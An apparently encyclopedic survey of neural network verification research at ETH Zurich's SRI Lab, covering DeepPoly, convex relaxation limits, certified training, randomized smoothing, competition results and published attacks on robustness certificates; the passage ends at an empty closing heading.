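# Formal verification at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab: its influence and its critics

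## How the lab proves a network robust, and where its proofs lose precision

The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab), led by Martin Vechev, is a research group in the computer science department of ETH Zurich in Switzerland. Since 2018 it has published methods for formally verifying neural networks, which means proving mathematically that a network meets a specification on every input in some set, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. The early papers dealt mostly with small changes to images. The lab's *Safe Artificial Intelligence* page also lists work on rotated images, generative models and the fair treatment of individuals. Six companies have grown out of the group's research, which now focuses mainly on large language models.

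### What a certificate asserts

Adversarial examples are the reason for this work. An attacker changes the pixels of an image that a network classifies correctly, so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network's answer changes. Most early defences looked effective but eventually failed against stronger attacks, according to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A proof would guarantee that the network withstands every attack the proof covers, including those nobody has tried yet.

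A network is locally robust at an input x if it gives the same label to every input in a perturbation set around x. This set contains every input whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most a small number ε. A certificate is a proof of local robustness for one particular x and ε. It does not prove robustness at other test inputs or show that the shared label is correct, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly and for which they can also prove robustness.

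Checking every perturbed image individually is infeasible. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that a standard image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so there would be 2^784 images to check even if each pixel could take only two values. Robustness can instead be proved by bounding numbers that the network computes. A classifier computes a score for each label and picks the highest, so it is robust if the correct label's score minus each other label's score stays above zero over the whole perturbation set.

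A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property it is asked to check. A certificate is only worth having if the verifier is sound. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed, so a property they fail to prove may still be true.

### Abstract interpretation: AI2 and DeepPoly

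The lab's central idea, abstract interpretation, comes from the analysis of ordinary software. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977. It runs a program on a simple shape that contains all the inputs of interest. Each step of the program turns the shape into a new one, which contains every value the step could produce and usually some values it could not. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) worked out these steps for the common layers of image classifiers and proved that the final shape always contains the true outputs. If the whole final shape lies where one label scores highest, every perturbed image in the starting shape gets that label. If part of it lies outside that region, the result is inconclusive, because the points outside may be ones the network can never produce.

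The choice of shape greatly affects precision. In an example from Gehr and colleagues, the inputs are four points in the plane. The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, a zonotope (a convex shape symmetric about its centre) contains seven, and a general polyhedron contains five. After one linear step, the first coordinate of the true points is never below −1, but the box includes values down to −3 and the zonotope down to −2. The zonotope is therefore tight enough to prove the true claim that this coordinate is at least −2, while the box is too loose to prove it. Polyhedra are tighter still, but they require too much computation for networks with thousands of neurons.

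Proofs can lose precision even on a very small network, such as one that computes y + ReLU(x − y), where ReLU(v) is v if v is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is x when x is larger and y otherwise, so the network computes max(x, y). If both inputs range over [0, 1], the output's true range is also [0, 1]. Suppose we want to prove that the output is at most 1.2.

Interval analysis, which uses boxes, bounds the network's values one operation at a time. The difference x − y lies in [−1, 1], its ReLU lies in [0, 1], and adding y, which also lies in [0, 1], gives [0, 2]. The output can't actually reach 2, because that would require both y and x − y to be 1, making x = 2, which is outside its range. The bound is too loose because the analysis treats the two occurrences of y as independent.

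DeepPoly, the verifier that Singh and colleagues built, keeps part of that information. It attaches to each value in the network one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, written in terms of earlier values, and it handles linear steps exactly. A ReLU whose input v lies in [l, u] is also easy when the sign of v is known: the output is 0 if u ≤ 0 and v if l ≥ 0. The hard case is l < 0 < u. There DeepPoly uses

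λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), with λ either 0 or 1.

When a ReLU's input v can range from a negative l to a positive u, DeepPoly bounds the output from above with the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The output is also at least 0 and at least v, and these two lower bounds and the line enclose a triangle, the tightest convex region around a ReLU considered alone. DeepPoly keeps only the lower bound that leaves the smaller area (0 when u ≤ −l), because keeping both can make the number of constraints explode as the analysis moves through the layers. Replacing the true curve with a larger convex region is called a convex relaxation. Baader, Müller and colleagues note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) that DeepPoly is mathematically identical to CROWN, which another group, Huan Zhang and colleagues, published in 2018.

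In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x − y) ≤ (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y bounds the output above by (x + y + 1)/2. Half of the y cancels, whereas interval analysis could not cancel any of it. The upper bound is largest at x = y = 1, where it equals 1.5. Since the ReLU is at least 0, the output is at least y, and hence at least 0. DeepPoly therefore returns [0, 1.5] and cannot prove the true claim that the output is at most 1.2. The loss of precision comes entirely from the upper line, which equals ½ at x = y = 1, where the ReLU's input and output are both 0.

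### Splitting into cases

Splitting the inputs into two cases fixes this. If x ≥ y, then ReLU(x − y) is x − y and the output is x. If x ≤ y, the ReLU is 0 and the output is y. Both are at most 1, and the two cases cover all the inputs, so the claim holds. The proof still depends on the linear bounds, because in the case x ≥ y, interval analysis would add y in [0, 1] to x − y in [0, 1] and get [0, 2] again.

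Branch and bound turns this technique into an algorithm. The verifier bounds the output with a relaxation. If the bound is too loose to decide the question, it picks a ReLU whose input sign is undecided, splits the problem in two and tries again on each part. Once every sign in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and a standard solver can settle the case exactly, so the method is complete.

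Splitting on an undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so k of them can produce 2^k. This can happen even in a simple network, such as one that finds the largest of d numbers by taking the maximum of two at a time, using d − 1 ReLUs. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that branch and bound with single-neuron relaxations must go through all 2^(d−1) sign combinations before its bounds on this network are exact. For 21 inputs that is over a million cases. In practice a verifier can stop as soon as its bound is tight enough to prove the claim. If the claim had been "at most 1.6", DeepPoly would have proved it without splitting. But Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exact verification is coNP-hard, so a complete method probably can't avoid exponential growth on some networks.

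### Whether a different network would help

The bound of 1.5 might be specific to how this network is written. Other networks also compute max(x, y), and training might find one that the verifier can bound more tightly. Vechev's group has studied this possibility for several relaxations, with mostly negative results.

In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) consider three points on a line, where −2 and 2 have one label and 0 has the other. The midpoints between neighboring points are −1 and 1, so a classifier can be robust at most up to distance 1 from each point. Some classifiers achieve this, even with a single hidden layer, but interval analysis cannot prove it at every radius below 1 for a ReLU network of any size or shape. Such a network would have to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so its output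 would be zero at both −1 and 1. The paper proves that for some smaller interval strictly between those two points, interval analysis then includes zero among the possible outputs, so it can prove neither label.

The negative result depends largely on the condition "at every radius below 1". An earlier paper, *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020), had proved that for every continuous function and every error tolerance, some network approximates the function within the tolerance and has interval bounds that are also that close to the truth. It follows that for any fixed radius below 1, such as 0.9, intervals can certify some network on the three points, though that network may need depth. Mirman and colleagues prove a stricter limit for networks with one hidden layer, on points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. At radius α, interval analysis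 cannot certify such a network on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine or more for α = 0.5. These limits don't apply to a verifier that can split the input interval, since interval bounds become exact as the pieces shrink, and finitely many pieces suffice wherever the output stays away from zero.

Relaxations tighter than intervals also have limited precision. Salman, Yang and colleagues at Microsoft Research and UCLA showed this experimentally in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019). They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation of this type to optimality, but the gap between what attacks could break and what verifiers could prove hardly narrowed. Baader and colleagues then proved that part of the problem is fundamental. Under the triangle relaxation, no finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) has exact bounds on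 every input box. The same is true under DeepPoly, because it is looser.

The proof supposes that such a network exists and reduces it to the example above. Some point on the line x = y has a small neighbourhood in which each ReLU's input either never changes sign or changes sign exactly where x = y. Inside that neighbourhood, the whole network, however deep, can be collapsed to b + w₁x + w₂y + α·ReLU(x − y) without loosening the analysis. To match the maximum, this expression must have b = 0, w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 and α = 1, which gives y + ReLU(x − y). The analysis computes an upper bound of 1.5 for that network, but the true bound is 1.

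This theorem applies only to functions of two or more inputs. With a single input, the triangle and DeepPoly can both be exact for any convex piecewise linear function if the network is built suitably. The theorem also concerns only exact bounds, which a certificate rarely needs. By the 2020 approximation result, some other network stays within 0.1 of max(x, y) and passes the "at most 1.2" test under plain intervals, though knowing that this network exists does not mean that anyone can train it. Finally, the theorem does not limit branch and bound, as the split on x − y showed.

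In the theorem, "single-neuron" means that the verifier bounds each ReLU using only the range of its own input v. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) bounds a single ReLU in terms of all the values that feed into it, which is enough to get past the barrier. In the example, ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y because neither x nor y exceeds 1. Adding y to both sides gives a bound of exactly 1 on ReLU(x − y) + y.

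### Relaxing several neurons together

Mao and colleagues study relaxations that can use this kind of joint information across any number of neurons in a layer. These relaxations derive the inequality just given, and so the exact range of max(x, y). The lab's first multi-neuron method, from 2019, would not have found the inequality. It groups only neurons with undecided signs, and the example has just one, so it falls back on the triangle relaxation and its upper bound of 1.5.

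More generally, they prove that every continuous piecewise linear function can be expressed by some ReLU network that the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. With single-neuron relaxations, no such network exists even for the maximum of two numbers. The construction is useless in practice, though, because it takes an existing network and adds a final stage that clips the output to its true minimum and maximum, which are the numbers the verifier was supposed to find.

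The barrier returns when a network must be verified as given. The paper's proof uses a network with one input x in [−1, 1] whose first layer computes a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(x). As x increases, the pair (a, b) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (2, 1). Any convex region that contains this path also contains the point (1, ½), which no input reaches. The remaining layers compute 2|a − 1| + 2|b − ½|. This is at least 1 everywhere on the path but 0 at (1, ½), so the relaxation cannot give a lower bound above 0. Scaling up the weights makes the error arbitrarily large.

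A relaxation that spans several layers still loses precision on deeper networks, because adding layers that do nothing can push a network's two halves too far apart to be treated jointly. Mao and colleagues show that a relaxation covering any fixed fraction of the depth, short of all of it, is imprecise by an arbitrarily large amount on some network. They call this the universal convex barrier, extend it to sigmoid and tanh networks, and have checked the proofs by computer in the Lean language. Relaxing the whole network at once would be exact, but it is no easier than the original problem.

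This theorem shows only that each multi-neuron relaxation is imprecise on some network, whereas the earlier one by Baader and colleagues fixes a function and rules out every network that computes it exactly. It doesn't imply that multi-neuron relaxations fail on most networks, or on the ones people train. The limit also doesn't apply to branch and bound. Splitting the example at x = 0 leaves two straight paths, and the relaxation recovers the true minimum of 1 on each. The paper concludes that a complete verifier should use relaxations as a subroutine inside branch and bound, where multi-neuron relaxations can greatly reduce the number of cases. For the maximum of d numbers, they need one case, while single-neuron relaxations need 2^(d−1). Each bound takes more computation, however, and the paper leaves a practical algorithm to future work. The lab's verifier MN-BaB had already combined multi-neuron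 relaxations with branch and bound in a weaker form.

### Certified training and randomized smoothing

The methods described so far take the network as given, whereas certified training changes it to make it easier to prove robust. At each training step, a relaxation provides an upper bound on the worst loss that any input in the perturbation set could cause. Training lowers that bound, which usually reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat. The best methods that Baader and colleagues survey use intervals, even though these are the loosest relaxation, because tighter ones produce a function that is much harder to optimise.

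Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It builds a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top label has probability at least p > ½ under noise of standard deviation σ, the new classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the input of Euclidean length below σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this bound is about 0.64.

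Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower bound for it by sampling. In most of their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying a radius within which the smoothed classifier was not robust. A certificate from DeepPoly or branch and bound has no such failure probability. If the verifier is sound and its code is correct, the property holds. The statistical certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier, including its noise and voting, not to the original network run once on a clean image.

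## Citations, competition results and the size of the networks verified

AI2, DeepPoly and DiffAI are the lab's best-known early works, and hundreds of later papers cite each of them. DiffAI is the 2018 method that Mirman, Gehr and Vechev used to bring abstract interpretation into training. The citation counts show little more than that the field knows the work, because a paper that builds a new verifier on DeepPoly adds one citation, the same as a paper that only lists it as related work. Counts also split the credit arbitrarily when two groups publish the same method, as happened with DeepPoly and CROWN. Tool descriptions are better evidence, because developers use them to explain what their code computes.

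### Where the lab's methods turn up

Several groups outside Zurich use DeepPoly or something very close to it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the DeepPoly paper among the sources of the bounds used by Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent. In the previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), nnenum's developers at Stony Brook University say they added one lower and one upper bound per neuron, which they compare to "the DeepPoly method or the CROWN approach". *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from the Technical University of Munich, uses a DeepPoly relaxation for part of its analysis of language models.

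AI2's influence is harder to isolate. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and CORA, from Munich, both pass zonotopes through a network, as AI2 did. But CORA was already available in 2015, three years before AI2, as a tool for analysing physical systems, so its use of zonotopes may not have come from Zurich.

The most successful verifier, α,β-CROWN, was developed from CROWN, and CROWN's first author, Huan Zhang, supervises its team. CROWN appeared at the NeurIPS conference in December 2018, and the lab's DeepPoly appeared at POPL a month later. The two methods compute the same bounds, so α,β-CROWN's record is good evidence for the approach both groups developed, but not evidence that the field would have lacked it without the lab.

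### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a counterexample has to produce an input that violates the property. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost.

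Instances come in groups called benchmarks, and the best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100. A benchmark of 12 instances therefore counts as much as one of 1,080. Entrants can propose benchmarks, and they vote on which ones enter the main ranking. The α,β-CROWN team proposed several of the image benchmarks discussed below. The ranking compares tools fairly on problems that the competitors chose, but it does not quite measure how useful each tool would be elsewhere.

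The lab entered the first two competitions with ERAN, which combined DeepPoly with the lab's zonotope and multi-neuron methods. The first, in 2020, had no ranking. In 2021 ERAN finished behind α,β-CROWN and VeriNet, a tool from Imperial College London. The lab's next entry, MN-BaB, came second to α,β-CROWN in 2022. The VNN-COMP website lists Mark Niklas Müller, one of MN-BaB's developers, as first author of that year's report. Such double roles are normal in this competition, and developers of CORA, NeuralSAT and nnenum have also helped write its reports.

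None of the seven tools ranked in 2025 came from the lab. α,β-CROWN led with 1566.9 points out of 1600, followed by NeuralSAT from George Mason University (1430.2) and PyRAT (1228.4). Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on one design, in which graphics processors compute linear bounds inside a branch-and-bound search. MN-BaB had the same general design.

The July 2026 results fit this pattern. Thirteen tools took part, again none from ETH, and α,β-CROWN won with 2344.0 points out of 2400. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Second place went to Vibecheck (2278.6), which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak at Stony Brook built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines zonotopes, linear bounds and branch and bound, all published techniques. A high ranking no longer requires years of engineering, so the lab's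 absence probably reflects its move to language models more than its ability to compete.

The 2026 entries also give a rough idea of how much branch and bound adds. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries CROWN's bounds with and without optimised slopes. It never splits a problem into cases. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. These counts somewhat overstate the difference, because the proposers of several image benchmarks had removed the instances that plain CROWN could prove. The two tools were much closer in finding counterexamples, with 1,007 for SuperSimple and 1,182 for α,β-CROWN.

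### How large the verified networks are

The networks in the competition's benchmarks have from a few hundred to 138 million parameters. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on seven of the benchmarks, taken from the reports by Kaulen and colleagues and by Ladner and colleagues. "Settled" means that the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample. The organisers redraw many of the instances each year, so small differences between the two years mean little.

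| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Collins (wear of aircraft parts) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 | 62 of 62 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
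| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

For comparison, Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer.

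The hardest benchmark in the table has some of the smallest networks, so difficulty doesn't simply increase with size. The largest network has 138 million parameters, and the remaining factor of 7,000 in size is not the only gap. Three other things matter at least as much as size.

The difficulty of verifying a network depends partly on how many of its inputs can vary. The largest lattice networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A verifier can divide the square of possible input values into small pieces and bound the output on each, but it cannot do this for a small colour image, which has 3,072 input values.

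The size of the perturbation set also matters. There were only 18 VGG-16 instances, and they range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, so "verified a network with 138 million parameters" can describe a very modest claim. In MetaRoom, a benchmark on indoor robot vision, the networks have up to 7.4 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties there in 2026, but for camera movements on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

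Training also matters, because a network trained without some form of robustness training may not have the properties a verifier tries to prove. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters, and its proposers mention no robustness training. No tool proved any property of these networks in either year, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 of the 45 instances in 2025. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that more of its ReLUs have an undecided sign, which makes the same property harder to prove.

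However, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that plain CROWN could certify from the CIFAR-100 benchmark, so the 129 of 200 in the table understates how often the tool succeeds on an ordinary image.

### Transformers and language models

The benchmark's two vision transformers share their basic architecture with language models, but they have 2 and 3 layers, while typical vision transformers have a dozen or more. The proposers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. The networks classify 59.78% and 62.21% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly. The perturbation is ε = 1/255, the smallest amount a pixel value can change in a standard image file. Even so, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the instances unresolved in both years.

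A tool named ACT was credited with all 200 in 2026, but there are good reasons to doubt this result. No other tool was credited with more than 123, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The proposers had also removed the images for which they could find an adversarial example, so a tool that wrongly reported "proved" every time would be hard to catch, a risk noted in the benchmark's own description.

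Transformers are difficult to verify because of attention, the step that determines how much each part of the input influences every other part. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose both equal x, with x in [−1, 1]. Their product is x², which lies in [0, 1], but interval analysis treats the factors as independent and returns [−1, 1]. The network then passes the products through softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1 and needs its own relaxation.

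The lab worked on this problem early. DeepT, which Bonaert, Dimitrov, Baader and Vechev presented at PLDI in 2021, extended zonotopes to products and softmax. It certified small text classifiers against attacks that replace words with synonyms, and did so far faster than checking every combination of synonyms. DeepT was an advance, but the networks it verified were tiny compared with the language models of the time.

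The 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues probably takes this line of work further than any other. They analyse GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, from input to output. Their method represents the product in attention exactly, as a quadratic expression, and replaces the stack of layers with a linear approximation plus an error term. This avoids the growth in the size of the description that makes a layer-by-layer analysis infeasible.

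Two features make the result weaker than it sounds. First, the perturbations are small shifts in the vectors that represent words inside the model. According to the paper, shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word. Second, for results that span several layers, the paper estimates the error term by sampling and multiplies it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. It also gives a formula for a guaranteed bound, but the reported results use the tighter estimate. Finding no counterexample in 450 tests is reassuring, but it is not the kind of proof that DeepPoly provides.

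Computing time also rises quickly. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method took about 2,700 seconds per sample and certified 41.1% of cases, while attacks and random sampling found no violation in 90.9%. Judging by the paper's figures, the inputs were only eight tokens long, whereas people routinely give current language models many thousands.

The safeNLP benchmark uses a language model but does not verify it. The language model converts sentences to vectors, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies them, deciding, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Verifiers can settle all 1,080 instances. However, the proofs cover only the classifier on boxes of vectors, so a rephrased sentence whose vector falls outside the box has no guarantee.

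### What provable robustness costs in accuracy

Six networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed to the 2026 competition show the current downside of certified training. They were trained with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted mix of the loss on the worst perturbed input that an attack finds and the upper bound on the loss that interval analysis gives.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a seven-layer network trained for ε = 2/255 reaches 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. For ε = 8/255, the figures fall to 57.19% and 35.49%. Networks trained without regard to robustness commonly exceed 95% ordinary accuracy. Few applications would accept the network trained for the larger radius, which misclassifies over 40% of unperturbed images and is certified on about a third of all images.

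Certified accuracy also depends on how long the verifier is allowed to run. A wider version of the network for ε = 2/255 has higher ordinary accuracy (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%). The lower figure may be due to timeouts, because α,β-CROWN reached its 1,000-second limit on 14.33% of the test images, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. If every unresolved case turned out to be robust, the wider network would reach 74.61% and the narrower one 72.62%, so nobody currently knows which is more robust.

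Training methods are also hard to compare because they have not all been tuned with equal care. In CTBench, presented at ICML in 2025, Mao, Balauca and Vechev retrained the leading methods under equal conditions. Nearly all of the methods did better than their original papers had reported, and much of the advantage claimed for newer ones disappeared once the older ones were tuned as carefully.

Jovanović, Balunović, Baader and Vechev studied why loose interval bounds often train better networks than tighter relaxations, although a tighter bound is closer to the quantity that training is supposed to reduce. They called this the paradox of certified training and traced it to the shape of the loss.

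A tiny change in a network's weights can make DeepPoly's lower bound on a ReLU's output jump from 0 to −1. Suppose the ReLU's input v ranges from −1 to u. If u is 0.99, DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower bound. If u is 1.01, it uses v, which can be as low as −1. The training loss may jump too, and the slope of the loss, which gradient descent follows to improve the network, doesn't show that a jump is near. The interval lower bound stays at 0 in both cases. Tighter relaxations also tend to depend on the weights in more complicated ways, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the loss a short distance away.

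The lab later tried a remedy that follows from this explanation, averaging the loss over random changes to the weights to smooth out the jumps. In many settings, tight relaxations then trained better networks than the leading interval-based methods did on the same architecture. So the problem seems to be the optimisation, and tight bounds may still be useful for training, though they require more computation.

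### The case for small networks

Defenders of verification can fairly reply that language models and photographs are the wrong test. The methods already work for some networks that control physical equipment, which are small and have few inputs but could kill people if they fail.

The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, are the standard example. The 45 networks each have 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. When Katz and colleagues first tried to verify ten safety properties in 2017, single checks took seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of under two minutes per instance, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them. The properties cover whole regions of possible situations, which makes them more useful than robustness around one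 photograph. Verification also found faults, with counterexamples in 47 of the 186 instances.

Collins Aerospace proposed its benchmark because aviation authorities require strong evidence before they approve a safety-critical function. The benchmark's networks estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. The properties to verify include robustness, monotonicity (the estimate must move in the right direction when certain readings change) and whether the estimate lies in a given range under given conditions. Six of the seven ranked tools settled every instance in 2025.

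In control problems, verifiers can sometimes cover every state a system may be in. The cersyve benchmark tests whether a safety certificate, itself a small network, is valid throughout a bounded state space of two to six dimensions. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve instances and refuted the other six. It also settled all 80 instances of a benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor drone controller, 68 of them with a proof. These proofs use a small neural network to model the drone's motion, so they hold for a real drone only to the extent that the model is accurate.

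## Attacks on certificates and arguments about what they leave out

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can do and wants to achieve. For most of the certificates described so far, the attacker starts from one image and may change each pixel by at most ε. Real attackers have no reason to keep to this limit. Putting a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by a lot, and tilting the sign changes many pixels. To get a message past a spam filter, an attacker can reword it or write a different one. A proof about small pixel changes can be correct without covering any of these attacks.

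A certificate for small changes under one measure of distance may not cover small changes under another. Suppose randomized smoothing certifies a Euclidean radius of 0.5 around a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values between 0 and 1. An attacker who shifts every value by 0.01, less than three brightness steps out of 255, moves the image by 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.55, which is outside the certified region. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) work out this mismatch for other ways of measuring distance and argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

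### Certificates for rotations and distortions

The lab has partly replied by extending its proofs to some of these other changes. Rotation needs its own method because moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixels by the full range of brightness, about 32 times ε = 8/255. A box wide enough to contain such changes would also contain images that look nothing like the original, and no useful classifier is robust on all of them.

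DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues at the lab presented at NeurIPS in 2019, starts from a range of rotation angles. It computes a region that contains every image those rotations can produce and passes it to DeepPoly. The same approach works for other geometric changes, such as scaling. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) gave the first certificates for distortions in which each pixel can move in its own direction. Many different verifiers can use its relaxations.

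Speed was a serious problem for the early geometric verifiers. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) built one for graphics processors that certifies images 60 to 42,600 times faster than its predecessors, which is fast enough to use during training. They also applied it to a network for autonomous driving. *Certified geometric robustness* (2026) presents Super-DeepG, which reaches significantly higher certified accuracy than an earlier fast verifier on networks that had no geometric training.

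A proof that a network withstands rotations of an image does not show that it withstands a sticker placed in the scene. Researchers have to describe each kind of change mathematically before they can prove anything about it, while an attacker needs only one kind that they left out. Rotations are easy to describe because a single angle determines the result, but nobody has a formula for all paraphrases of a sentence.

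### Certified wrong answers

Cullen and colleagues name three gaps between certificates and security. Practitioners lack clear criteria for choosing a certification method, and the word "guaranteed" may lead users to neglect other precautions. They call the third gap "detection without distinction". A certificate shows that the network's answer stays the same for nearby inputs, but not that the answer is right or that nobody has tampered with the input.

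Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign until the network labels it as a speed limit. If the network gives every nearby image the same wrong label, a verifier will correctly certify that label as robust. The paper gives the example of a smoothed classifier that assigns the same label to every input with probability 0.75. Under the formula of Cohen and colleagues, its certified radius is about 0.67σ everywhere, although it has learned nothing. Certified accuracy avoids this problem in research, but nobody knows the true label when a deployed system receives a new image.

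To replace a correct answer with a certified wrong one, an attacker must change the image by more than the certified radius r. If the change were smaller, the original would lie inside the region certified around the altered image, and the network would give both images the same label. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether people would notice a change larger than r.

In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (AAAI 2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues tested attacks on certified classifiers using ImageNet, a large photograph collection. For each model and noise level, they took 100 images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly, altered selected regions of each, and recorded the new label and its certified radius. In one example, the original image had a radius of 0.40, and the altered image received a wrong label with a radius of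 1.23. The change had a Euclidean size of 4, more than three times the new radius. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet input, that would be only about 0.01 per value. An earlier method, Shadow Attack, needed a change of 13.28 on the same image to get a radius of 1.14.

One of the defences they attacked was an ensemble of three networks that the lab had proposed in 2022. At the lowest noise level, their attack changed the label of nearly every image, while Shadow Attack changed about 40%. When the attacker had to obtain one particular wrong label, their attack succeeded on over 80% of images and Shadow Attack on just over 20%. More noise helped the defence somewhat, since at the highest level the false certificates had smaller radii than the original ones.

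It is less clear how visible the changes are. In a user study, participants judged the new images more natural than Shadow Attack's in 58 to 74% of comparisons, depending on the size of the change. The study compared two attacks and didn't measure how often people would notice that someone had altered a photograph.

Vo and colleagues stress that the certificates remain valid. They tested only randomized smoothing, so their success rates are weak evidence about DeepPoly or branch and bound. But deterministic proofs can also certify wrong answers. The lab's *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses DeepPoly and DeepG to certify whole regions of adversarial examples.

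Cullen and colleagues recommend that organisations treat a certificate as one signal alongside other screening and human review. They say researchers should compare how much computation different kinds of certificate require, as VNN-COMP does for one kind, and test certificates on more varied data. They also call for certificates that cover more kinds of attack, and for shared, audited code modelled on OpenDP, an open-source project for data privacy.

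The paper also considers the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none. It accepts this but predicts "security theatre", because users will rely on the guarantee too much. The prediction is plausible, but the paper offers no evidence about how users of certified systems behave, and calls for research on the question.

### Certificates as a guide for attackers

If a system publishes a certified radius with each answer, an attacker knows that no adversarial example lies within that radius and can skip that part of the search. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack that uses this information and compared it with standard attacks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. According to the paper, it produced the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change to the input by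 more than 10%.

The advantage varied between datasets. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the median change was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the next best attack. On ImageNet the medians were 1.14 and 2.05. These medians include only successful attacks, and the new attack succeeded on only 63% of the ImageNet images while the other succeeded on 82%, so part of the difference may come from which images each attack succeeded on.

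No certificate failed in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples were typically about 56% further away than the certified radius. Defenders can also use the attack to see how much larger the certified radius could possibly become.

Nearly all the tests used randomized smoothing. The exception used a small MNIST network with interval bounds, and there the attack again beat a standard one, though the researchers had not fully tuned either. The effect therefore probably extends to deterministic methods that report a radius for each input, while a proof for one fixed ε gives an attacker less information.

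The paper recommends keeping certificates and class probabilities secret. For deterministic proofs, secrecy helps only if the network's weights are secret too, since anyone with the weights can run a verifier on them.

### When the proof is wrong

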